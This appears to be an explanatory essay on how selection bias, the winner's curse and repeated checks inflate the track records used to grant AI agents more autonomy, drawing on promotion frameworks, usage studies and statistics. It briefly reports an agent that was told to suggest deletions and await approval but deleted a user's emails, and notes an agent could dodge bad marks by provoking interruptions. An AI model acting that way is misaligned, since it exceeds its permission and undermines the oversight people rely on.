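# Selection Bias in the Track Records Used to Give AI Agents More Autonomy

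## How a track record becomes a permission

An AI agent's track record is the log of how its past tasks turned out, which people use as evidence of how it will perform. Organisations increasingly consult these records when deciding whether to let an agent do more without asking a human first. Selection bias is the error that arises when outcomes affect which agents or outcomes people see. For example, someone may have picked the agent because it came first among several, checked it repeatedly until it passed, or lost track of its failures. The success rate can then be too high even if every entry in the record is accurate.

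### Agents, permissions and levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an AI agent as a software system, containing one or more AI models, that operates in an environment and takes actions within it. It acts through tools, which are programs that let it search a mailbox, edit a file, run code or issue a refund. Its permissions determine which tools it may use, what it may use them on, and whose approval it needs first. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed the agent to run without its user's involvement, and distinguish it from the agent's reach. For example, an agent with dozens of tools has a lot of reach but very little autonomy if it stops to ask before using any of them.

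The scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At the fifth level, an observer can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

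Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability, so even a very capable agent may have to ask before every step. Someone therefore has to choose the level and have grounds for the choice. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) limits autonomy to levels whose consequences the organisation is prepared to answer for. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, gives security teams a table with one row per workflow, recording the level of autonomy, the person who answers for it and the date the grant expires. Teams then widen the grants as their trust in the AI grows.

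A promotion is a decision to let an agent do more without human approval. A promotion rule is the stated condition that an agent's track record must meet to trigger or permit a promotion.

### Three promotion rules

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published in August 2026 by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, provides the most concrete template. Every new agent starts in tier T1, however well it did in testing, and can only read and list. The system then scores it from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25 per cent of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20 per cent each, and efficiency 15 per cent. A score of 41 to 70 puts the agent in T2, where it can also write but a human approves anything high-risk. A score of 71 to 90 puts it in T3, where it can execute and modify while the system flags anomalies for review. A score of 91 or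 more puts it in T4, where it has full access and is audited only after the fact.

To move up a tier, an agent must hold a score five points above the next tier's floor for an entire window. It moves down as soon as its score falls below its current tier's floor. An agent therefore needs 96 to enter T4 but only 91 to stay there. Because the score is a weighted average, a high score in one dimension can make up for a low score in another. An agent with full marks on everything else reaches 96 with an accuracy score of 84, and it would stay in T4 with an accuracy score of 64. AWS prevents this for safety by setting a separate floor, and it also caps the safety score based on how often operators reject the agent's proposals (a 30 per cent rejection rate caps it at 70). The template has no such floor for accuracy.

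Fifty actions are also less evidence than fifty tasks. An action here is one tool call. A single task may take dozens, and one misreading at the start can make them all wrong. New versions of the agent also go through a second check, in which each change to its prompt, configuration or tools triggers a run through test cases with known answers. One unauthorised tool call in an adversarial case blocks the release. The post contains no data on how agents performed after promotion.

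In *The Digital Apprentice* (June 2026), Weber and Taneja count how often a human has to correct the agent. They grant autonomy separately for each skill, so one agent can hold different permissions for different kinds of work. Each skill starts with observation only, then moves to a sandbox where a human reviews every output, then to a drafting stage where a human approves each output before it has any outside effect, and finally to independent execution under monitoring.

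The rule works on windows of N consecutive outputs for one skill. Let c(x) be 1 if output x needed a correction and 0 if it did not. The correction rate of a window W is

ρ(W) = (1/N) · Σ c(x), summed over the outputs x in W.

After window number t, the skill moves up a tier if and only if

ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃), and ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ, and H = 1.

The correction rate must be lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a ceiling τ, and a human must have given explicit authorisation (H). If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs in the window must also reach a quality threshold. Whoever deploys the system chooses N and τ.

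The requirement that the rate be falling adds less than it seems to. If an agent's true correction rate stays at 10 per cent and each window has 50 outputs, chance alone makes the later window better than the earlier one about 43 times in 100. An agent that needed no corrections in either window fails the test, because its rate did not fall. Promotion therefore depends mostly on the ceiling τ and on the human who signs. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can also come from a reviewer who has stopped checking. Their pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts per arm, measured output quality and did not test the promotion rule.

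*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes the third design, which is the most elaborate and the least settled. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The current version is dated 5 September 2026 and expires in March 2027. The task force's document tracker lists it as an individual draft that belongs to none of its publication streams, so it is not an adopted standard.

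It gives each agent five scores between 0 and 1, all starting at 0.5:

- self-assessment: how well the agent's stated confidence matches whether the policy system then permits its actions;
- judgement: how its requests for human help turn out;
- effectiveness: the share of sessions that reach their goal;
- precision: how rarely it has to undo its own steps;
- adaptability: how often it recovers after a refusal.

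The system recommends wider authority when all five scores reach thresholds the operator has set, each score is based on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and no strongly negative event has occurred in the past 30 days. A human must then approve and sign, and operators cannot switch that requirement off. Without new evidence, the gap between a score and the 0.5 baseline shrinks by at least half every 30 to 60 days, depending on the score. For example, a judgement score of 0.88 falls to 0.69 after 45 idle days.

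Sato gives the example of an invented travel-booking agent that reached its goal in 26 of 30 sessions and received the highest ceiling because of that record. Its judgement score of 0.88 was based on three requests for help. The 20-session minimum does not prevent this, because it counts sessions rather than requests, and an agent may go many sessions without asking for help.

Other designs combine the same elements differently. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, recommends at least 3, 5 and 8 work cycles at successive tiers before a promotion, with the error rate below a threshold and no critical errors. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on network operations, combines the success rate with the rate of unnecessary or incorrect actions and the rate at which humans override the agent. *Soei* (2026) reserves unattended merging and deployment of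 code for agents that meet the strictest of its evidence requirements. All three make demotion automatic or immediate when results turn bad. How a given run of outcomes should translate into a given level is much less settled. In *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), a severe regression may lower a skill's level automatically and only a human may raise it, but the paper says that how outcomes should otherwise move it "is open".

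### Trust that grows without a rule

Users also widen an agent's permissions without a formula. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on usage of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with full automatic approval, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

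Anthropic interprets the gradual slope as a steady accumulation of trust, and adds that some users may just have taken time to configure the product to their liking. Another explanation is that people who reach 750 sessions are those who didn't give up on the tool, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, which suggests that many of them are still watching it.

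Six months later the default changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans run by default in a mode where an automated classifier reviews each action in place of the user. The agent therefore has much of its latitude from the start, before those users have any record of their own by which to judge it.

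The February study also contains the best argument against simply being strict. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that agents get less latitude in practice than they could handle. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases. If better models were the only cause, it should have come in jumps, so the existing models could presumably do more than people were letting them do. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The study also cites an estimate by the AI evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

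That last comparison is the weakest part. Anthropic itself warns that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, in a setting with no real consequences, and not how long an agent runs. A 50 per cent success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent alone with five-hour jobs. But the general point doesn't depend on that comparison. If a competent agent has to wait for a human at every step, the work is slower and the human reviews steps that did not need review. The August post puts the gain at about 25 per cent more code contributions from users of the automatic mode on team and enterprise plans, but those users chose the mode and may have been more productive anyway.

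### What 45 successes in 50 tasks can establish

Withholding permission has drawbacks, and so does granting it wrongly. How often each mistake happens depends on how well the record reflects the agent. The observed success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks in the record. The true success rate, p, is the share of tasks of a given kind that the agent would complete correctly in the long run, which nobody can observe. An agent with 45 successes in 50 tasks has an observed rate of 90 per cent, but agents with quite different true rates could have produced the same record.

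If each task succeeds independently with probability p, the number of successes in n tasks has variance np(1−p). Dividing the count by n divides the variance by n², and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the observed and the true rate:

√(p(1−p)/n).

Using the observed 0.9 as an estimate of p, with n = 50, the standard error is √(0.09/50), or about 4.2 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval by Wilson's method, which suits rates near 100 per cent, runs from about 79 to 96 per cent. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so the organisation would need 900 tasks to reduce it to one percentage point.

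Suppose now that an organisation wants a true success rate of at least 90 per cent, and promotes any agent that succeeds in at least 45 of 50 tasks. It can go wrong in two ways. A false promotion is the promotion of an agent whose true success rate is below the required level. The opposite mistake is to withhold permission from an agent that qualifies. The binomial distribution gives the chance of promotion for any true rate, here with a stricter bar of 48 alongside:

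| True success rate | Promoted if at least 45 of 50 succeed | Promoted if at least 48 of 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 85% | 22% | 1% |
| 90% | 62% | 11% |
| 95% | 96% | 54% |

Under the first rule, an agent with a true success rate of 85 per cent, which should not pass, passes more than one time in five. The stricter bar prevents nearly all of these passes, but it also rejects almost half of the agents that are right 95 per cent of the time. Moving the bar reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and only more evidence reduces both. If the rule requires 450 successes in 500 tasks, the 85 per cent agent passes less than one time in a thousand, and the 95 per cent agent almost always passes.

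All of this holds for "tasks of a given kind", and the kind can change without anybody noticing. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an agent that had handled a test inbox well for weeks. In February 2026 its user, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, pointed it at her much larger real inbox. She told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but it started deleting. Its record on the test inbox may have been sound, but that was a different task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats success in a sandbox as grounds for small, closely monitored and preferably reversible steps in live use, rather than for granting the agent full authority at once.

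### Where selection enters

The standard error applies when one agent attempts a number of tasks fixed in advance and every outcome is recorded. The published designs depart from these conditions in three ways.

One is the choice of agent. The first use Sato lists for the five scores is to pick among several agents authorised for the same task, taking the one with the highest judgement score where actions are irreversible and the one with the highest effectiveness score where time is short. This is sensible, but the top-scoring agent tends to be lucky as well as good, so its score will usually overstate how good it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

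Promotion also depends on when the record is checked. AWS's score covers an agent's last 50 actions, so it changes with each new one. An agent that falls short is considered again after its next action, and each further check is another chance to pass on a good run. Weber and Taneja use non-overlapping windows for promotion, which makes these checks less frequent but doesn't limit their number. *HAIF* sets a minimum number of cycles before promotion but no maximum.

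The third place selection bias can enter is the log itself. *The Digital Apprentice* counts a mistake that no reviewer notices as an output that needed no correction. Sato insists that interrupted sessions must still count, since otherwise an agent could escape a bad mark by provoking the interruption. Yet Sato's draft lets a human exempt reversals that had an outside cause, and scores a session as neutral for effectiveness if the agent itself chose to close it. It also ties the record to the agent's identity in the system, so a replacement with a new identity starts again at 0.5, without the failures of the agent it replaced.

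## Why the best of many records overstates the agent behind it

An agent's observed success rate is its true success rate plus luck, which can be good or bad. If an organisation looks at a single agent and decides in advance how many tasks to count, the luck averages out to zero. But if it compares several agents and picks the one with the highest record, it usually picks one that was lucky, whether or not that agent is also good. The luck doesn't carry over to later tasks, so the agent tends to do worse after it is chosen than before.

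This overstatement is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The later decline is called regression to the mean. An extreme result is partly luck, so the next one tends to be more ordinary.

### Twenty identical agents

Suppose an organisation tests twenty agents. Each has a true success rate of 90 per cent and attempts 50 tasks, and their results are independent. The average agent gets 45 right. The best of the twenty gets 48.5 right on average, or 97 per cent, and the worst gets 40.7, or 81 per cent. The chance that at least one agent scores 49 or more is about 50 per cent. The organisation will typically see a gap of about this size between the best and worst records even though the agents are equally reliable.

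It promotes the top one. Anyone going by the record would expect that agent to fail 3 tasks in 100, but it fails 10. If it handles 1,000 tasks a month without approval, about 100 go wrong instead of the expected 30. The agent hasn't changed, but a manager who sees its success rate fall from 97 to 90 per cent may well blame the new permissions, a model update or a harder batch of work, and look for a fault that doesn't exist.

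Setting a high passing score doesn't remove the problem. An agent with a true success rate of 85 per cent has only about a 1 per cent chance of getting at least 48 of 50 tasks right. If twenty such agents are tested, the chance that at least one reaches that score is 25 per cent. If the required true success rate is 90 per cent, promoting that agent would be a false promotion.

### The size of the overstatement

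An agent's observed rate can be written as p + SE × Z. Here p is the true success rate, SE is the standard error, and Z is the agent's luck measured in standard errors. With enough tasks, Z roughly follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If all the candidates have the same p, the one with the highest record is the one with the highest Z, so

expected overstatement ≈ SE × m(N),

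where m(N) is the average value of the highest of N standard normal draws. For twenty candidates m(N) is 1.87. The standard error for 50 tasks at 90 per cent is 4.2 percentage points, so the formula gives an overstatement of 7.9 points. The exact binomial figure is 7.0. The formula comes out too high because no agent can score above 100 per cent, which leaves less room for good luck than the bell curve assumes.

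| Number of candidates | m(N) | Overstatement by the formula (points) | Exact average of the best record, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.4 | 46.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.9 | 47.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.5 | 48.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.9 | 48.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.6 | 49.4 |

The first few candidates inflate the best record the most. Going from one candidate to five adds 2.3 tasks, while going from twenty to a hundred adds only 0.9, so a team that compared only five configurations can't assume it has avoided this bias. N also has to include every candidate that someone could have chosen, even those left out of the final comparison, such as the private variants that AI developers have tested on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

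Longer records reduce the overstatement, but slowly, because it shrinks in proportion to the standard error. It is about 4 points with 200 tasks per agent and about 2 with 800.

Records of different lengths cause a further problem. An agent with a true success rate of 90 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of a perfect record over 10 tasks, but only a 0.5 per cent chance over 50. If an organisation ranks new and established agents in the same list, the new ones will fill the top and bottom because they have done fewer tasks. The agent with the highest rate then tends to be the one with the least evidence behind it.

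### When some candidates really are better

Twenty identical agents are an extreme case. In a 2006 paper, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler studied the general case, in which the options may differ, and called the effect the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

Call the agent with the highest observed rate W, and the agent with the highest true rate B. They may or may not be the same agent. W's observed rate is at least as high as B's, since it is the highest of all. W's true rate is no higher than B's. It follows that

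(W's observed rate − W's true rate) ≥ (B's observed rate − B's true rate).

Luck doesn't affect which agent is B, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the winner's overstatement, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if luck sometimes puts the wrong agent first. The proof assumes only that each agent's record is correct on average before anyone selects. The results don't have to be independent or follow a bell curve.

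The overstatement is smaller when the agents really differ, because luck then decides the ranking less often. The 2006 paper simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the published results. In the corrected results, when the options have equal true values, the winner's value is overstated by 0.85 standard errors and the choice is correct one time in three. With gaps of one standard error, the overstatement falls to 0.54 and the choice is correct 73 per cent of the time; with gaps of two, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent.

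The original paper gave 0.22 for gaps of one standard error, which made the curse look much easier to avoid, and Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures. For agents with 50 tasks each, gaps of one standard error would mean true rates of roughly 86, 90 and 94 per cent. Even with differences this large, where the worst agent fails more than twice as often as the best, the winner's record would still be about two percentage points too high.

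With many candidates it is easier to describe the differences by their spread. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let s be the standard deviation of the true values across candidates, and e the standard deviation of the luck specific to each one. Then

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × m(N), where σ² = s² + e² and h² = s²/σ².

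The quantity h² is the share of the variation in the records that comes from real differences. The winner's lead over the average record is σ × m(N), of which a share h² is real and the rest is luck.

For example, suppose twenty agents have true success rates that average 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points. With 50 tasks each, luck has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so h² is one third. The best record will be about 13 points above average, at 93 per cent, but the agent behind it has an expected true rate of about 84 per cent. The organisation was right to choose this agent, which is probably better than a typical candidate, but it would be wrong to expect a 93 per cent success rate in future.

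The overstatement is smaller when the agents' results are positively correlated. If all the agents attempt the same tasks, an easy batch raises every record without changing which agent comes first. The 2006 paper illustrates this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case an estimate that is too high wins. If the errors are always the same, the chance is 50 per cent and the winner's estimate is correct on average.

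In the example of twenty identical agents, if half of the variance in luck were shared, the overstatement predicted by the formula would fall from 7.9 to 5.6 points. Giving every candidate the same tasks is therefore an easy way to make a comparison fairer. But it doesn't make the winner's rate a reliable forecast, because an easy batch of tasks would inflate all twenty agents' rates.

All of this assumes that records are right on average, and some are not. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined a common procedure in which analysts fit a predictive model to past data, use it to choose an action for each person, and then also use a predictive model to estimate the benefit. They simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one, but the procedure still reported employment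 gains of around 60 per cent. They also proved that the false gain can survive even if analysts train separate models on separate data for choosing and evaluating, as long as the models have systematic errors. Of 55 papers they found in *Management Science*, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

An automatic scorer could also distort an agent's track record. If it consistently overrates confident answers, picking the highest-scoring of twenty agents will favour those that sound confident. Marking more tasks with the same scorer would not correct this bias, but would make the organisation surer of the wrong choice.

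### Systems that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang derived their formula for AI systems that try to improve themselves. Such a system repeatedly proposes changes to its own instructions, scores each version on a small set of test items, and keeps the best version if it beats the current one. Each replacement resembles a small promotion, and the score used to choose the new version often also serves as the record of progress.

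The experiments used small language models from the Qwen family. In each round the model wrote four rewrites of its instructions for one of three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting banking queries by topic (Banking77) or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The loop chose among them using the same 16, 64 or 256 items in every round. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used.

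The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites were better than the version they would replace. The scarcity of real improvements makes the overstatement worse, because a harmful change is accepted only when measurement error makes it look good. Hu and Tang consider a single rewrite that is truly worse by one standard error. Its measured effect is right on average, but if the system accepts it only when it looks like an improvement, the accepted measurements are too high by 1.53 standard errors. An organisation that acts only on good results can therefore suffer from the winner's curse even with just one candidate.

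The hypotheses and design of the main study were written down before the runs began. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each method. When the loop had only 16 selection items, its final score was between 13 and 20 points higher than real accuracy. With 256 items, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points. On Banking77, the reported gain with 16 items was 12.5 points, but real accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

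The theory's predictions were accurate on average. Among 72 first-round replacements, where no earlier choice had used the items, the observed overstatement with 16 items was 9.1 points, against a predicted 9.0. With 64 items, it was 3.2 points, against a predicted 3.8. The theory was much less reliable for single combinations of model and task. With 16 items, it predicted 5.9 points in one case where the actual figure was 1.9, and 7.0 in another where it was 12.9. The formula is therefore useful for estimating the average overstatement, but unreliable for correcting a single score.

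A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed the same pattern when it started from instructions that already worked well. These are the average results of the four planned runs:

| Task | Selection items | Reported gain (points) | Real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The systems chosen with small selection sets had better reported results but performed worse. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, an existing tool that optimises instructions. With 16 selection items, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, where the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77 it reported 18.8 points, where the real gain was 1.2. Using more selection items didn't reliably improve GEPA's final product, but it did bring the reported gains closer to the real ones.

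A natural response is to demand stronger evidence before each replacement. Hu and Tang compared the simple rule of keeping anything that scores better with three stricter rules:

- a statistical test that accepts a rewrite only if its advantage is significant at the 5 per cent level;
- a rule that picks a winner on half of the items and requires it to win again on the other half;
- a rule that uses earlier runs to estimate how much of a measured gain is likely to be real.

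None of them reliably improved the final result. With 16 items, the second rule ended 1.6 points below the simple one on average and the third 2.1 points below, although both differences could be due to chance. The significance test lost most of the available gain on TREC.

One possible reason is that the simple rule becomes stricter by itself. The current version was selected partly by luck, so its score on the reused items is inflated, and a challenger has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though their experiments do not isolate it as the cause. Organisations could have the same problem if they compare new agents with the record that got the current agent promoted, because a better successor might look worse. Comparing it with the current agent's results since promotion would be fairer.

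The failure of the stricter rules is also weaker evidence against caution than it looks. Hu and Tang judged each rule by the system's final accuracy, and a bad rewrite lowers accuracy by a few points until a later one replaces it. A false promotion can do far more harm if the agent's actions are hard to undo. They also did not test agents or coding tasks. Agents often behave differently when they attempt the same task twice, and this added luck would probably increase the overstatement.

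Scoring the first and last versions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as many of the gains, so 64 items are enough to detect a badly inflated record but too few to confirm a difference of a few points.

### Why promoted workers get worse

Employers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1969 Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull published a satirical book on the "Peter Principle", the idea that people rise through an organisation until they reach a job they can't do. Lazear (2003), in *The Peter Principle*, argues that promoted workers would seem to get worse even if firms made every promotion decision correctly.

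In Lazear's model, a worker's performance in a given period is A + ε, where A is permanent ability and ε is a temporary component that averages zero and is independent from one period to the next. The firm observes only the sum, and it promotes a worker whose first-period performance, A + ε₁, exceeds a bar A*. A high ε₁ helps a worker clear the bar, so the average ε₁ among promoted workers is above zero. Their second-period component, ε₂, still averages zero, so their average performance falls after promotion.

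Lazear gives the example of a firm that promotes anyone who tosses three heads in a row. One person in eight succeeds. When the firm asks those people to do it again, seven out of eight do worse. The example is extreme because it involves no skill. The decline is smaller when temporary factors such as luck contribute less to the result.

Workers who miss out on promotion had below-average luck, so they tend to improve afterwards. Promoted workers might also decline because they had been working harder to win the promotion, but in that case the workers who missed out would ease off too. If those workers improve while the promoted ones decline, luck is the more likely cause. An organisation can make the same check on its agents by continuing to log the ones it didn't promote.

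A sensible firm anticipates the decline and raises the bar for promotion. In Lazear's numerical example, ability and luck vary equally. Workers with ability above 2 would be more productive in the harder job, but the firm should promote only those whose observed performance exceeds 4.01. When half of the variation is luck, the best estimate of a worker's ability is halfway between the observed performance and the average, which is zero here, so the bar has to double. If luck varies much less, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bar drops almost to 2.

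The same reasoning gives a threshold for AI agents. In the earlier group, true success rates average 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the organisation wants an agent from this group with an expected true rate of 85 per cent, it has to require an observed rate of 95 per cent over 50 tasks, or 87.5 per cent over 200. If it wants 90 per cent, 50 tasks are too few, because even a perfect record implies an expected true rate of only about 87 per cent. Over 200 tasks, an observed rate of 95 per cent would be enough.

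Lazear shows that raising the bar is not always right. If more than half of the workers are suited to the harder job, a mediocre record is more likely to be bad luck, so the firm should set the bar lower than it would if it could see ability directly. Similarly, a very strict promotion rule would hold back many qualified agents in an organisation where most are good enough.

The firm can also wait for more evidence, which improves the decision but keeps able workers in the wrong job for longer. In Lazear's example, waiting one more period for a perfect measure of ability raises average output only from 3.000 to 3.004, partly because just 2 per cent of the workers belong in the harder job. Waiting becomes more useful as luck plays a larger part in performance. It should also be more useful where a wrong promotion does serious damage, which the model does not include.

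### When the new job needs different skills

Luck aside, a promoted worker may struggle because the new job is different. Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied this in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, using records from 131 US firms between 2005 and 2011. The records covered 38,843 sales workers, of whom 1,553 became managers.

A salesperson with twice the sales of an otherwise similar colleague had a 32 per cent higher chance of being promoted to manager in a given month. To judge the new managers, Benson and colleagues looked at how subordinates' sales changed when they switched managers. Managers who had sold twice as much before promotion lowered each subordinate's sales by about 6 per cent.

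Selection alone could have produced that result. Nobody can observe how the workers who stayed in sales would have performed as managers, and a weak seller who was promoted probably had other strengths that the firm could see. Benson and colleagues therefore compared people who narrowly qualified for promotion, using months when a firm promoted unusually many people for reasons unrelated to the individual worker. Among these people, the weakest third of sellers made the best managers and the strongest third made the worst.

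Benson and colleagues estimate that subordinates' sales would have been about 30 per cent higher if the firms had promoted the best potential manager in each team. They don't conclude that the firms were making a mistake, because the estimate leaves out a possible benefit, that the prospect of promotion motivates everyone else to sell more. This defence is of little use to an organisation that widens the permissions of software agents, because they don't need the prospect of promotion to keep working.

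Regression to the mean can't explain these findings. In Lazear's basic model, the best performers decline after promotion but remain the best candidates on average. In the sales data, higher past sales went with worse management, so the firms could have done better by choosing other people. Benson and colleagues also considered whether a team's lucky spell might have led to a promotion and then faded, making the new manager look bad. Among managers who took over a team of new people, the pattern was, if anything, slightly stronger.

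The two causes call for different remedies. If an agent's record was lucky, a longer record or a stricter threshold will help. If the wider permissions involve different work, the organisation may learn very little from a thousand more of the old tasks. An agent that drafted refunds for a human to approve may never have had to recognise a fraudulent request, because the human did that. The organisation can tell the causes apart by still giving the promoted agent some of its old tasks. If its success rate on those has fallen too, the original record was probably inflated. If it does the old work as well as before and fails only at the new work, the organisation measured the wrong skill.

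## How repeated checks promote agents that do not qualify

The winner's curse makes a chosen agent's record look better than the agent is. An unqualified agent can also pass a promotion rule by luck, even when it is not compared with rivals. This is more likely to happen when an organisation tests many agents at once or tests the same agent repeatedly.

### Many agents tested at once

Suppose an organisation requires a true success rate above 90 per cent. It sets the bar so that an agent at exactly 90 per cent, which just fails to qualify, passes 5 per cent of the time. It then tests 40 pairs of agent and permission, such as the billing agent and the power to issue refunds. If every agent is at exactly 90 per cent and the results are independent, two pairs pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. The organisation will therefore probably promote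 an agent that does not qualify, even though each test has the intended error rate. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons.

The standard corrections use p-values. Here, an agent's p-value is the chance that an agent whose true success rate is exactly 90 per cent would do at least as well. For 193 successes in 200 tasks, the p-value is 0.0005.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value of at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance of any false promotion, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore at most 40 × 0.00125, or 5 per cent, even if the results are correlated.

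The correction makes it much harder for an agent to pass. With 50 tasks per pair, no agent can pass, because even a perfect record has a p-value of 0.005, which is above the corrected threshold. With 200 tasks, the correction increases the number of successes required from 188 to 193, and the chance that an agent with a true success rate of 95 per cent passes falls from 80 per cent to 21 per cent.

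Sture Holm's 1979 procedure gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never promotes fewer agents. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/40, the second with 0.05/39 and so on, and promotes agents until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The guarantee holds because every agent promoted before the first mistake was qualified. The divisor at that point is therefore at least as large as the number of unqualified agents, so the Bonferroni argument still applies.

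In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the average share of promotions that are false, counted as zero when there are no promotions. Their procedure also ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most i × 0.05/40 and promotes every agent up to that rank. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

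In the following example each of the 40 pairs has attempted 200 tasks, and nobody outside the top five has more than 185 successes:

| Rank | Successes | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 193 | 0.0005 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 192 | 0.0014 | 0.00125 | 0.00128 | 0.00250 |
| 3 | 191 | 0.0035 | 0.00125 | 0.00132 | 0.00375 |
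| 4 | 190 | 0.0081 | 0.00125 | 0.00135 | 0.00500 |
| 5 | 189 | 0.0168 | 0.00125 | 0.00139 | 0.00625 |

Bonferroni and Holm promote one agent, and Benjamini–Hochberg promotes three.

For permissions that allow irreversible harm, such as deleting records or sending payments, the organisation should control the family-wise error rate, because a single false promotion may cause that harm. For low-stakes, reversible permissions, such as drafting replies or labelling tickets, controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense, because if 5 promotions in 100 are mistakes, someone can undo them.

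Harmless and risky permissions should not share one Benjamini–Hochberg list. If 30 easy, harmless permissions pass, the pair ranked 31st can pass with a p-value as high as 0.039, and that pair might include access to payments. The share of false promotions across the whole list could stay low while the risky permissions got almost no protection.

A strict correction for repeated comparisons can prevent false promotions, but it gives up much more improvement when test data are limited. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies forest cover. Promoting whichever change scored best on 2,000 test items produced 75 false promotions over 30 runs, about a fifth of all promotions. A Bonferroni-style rule, which divided a 5 per cent error rate by the 1,600 possible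 comparisons, produced none. But it made only 1.3 promotions per run, and the final program improved by 2.35 percentage points instead of 7.04. With 10,000 test items, the program improved by 6.90 points under the same rule, still with no false promotions.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared two gates that control the family-wise error rate with their own gate, which limits the share of bad updates among those accepted. They ran the tests over 30 rounds, using two language models and three benchmarks. One family-wise gate never accepted an update, and the other accepted three across all its runs. Their own gate permits more error as it accepts more updates. On average, 2.78 per cent of the updates it accepted brought no improvement, against 45.59 per cent for a simple rule that kept any update with a higher score. The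 gate's formal guarantee is much weaker, because the settings permitted up to 30 per cent of accepted updates to lower performance by ten points or more. The final gains were close, at 24.8 points for their gate and 23.6 for the simple rule.

### One agent checked again and again

Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide when to stop collecting evidence. An organisation does this whenever it keeps checking an agent until the agent passes.

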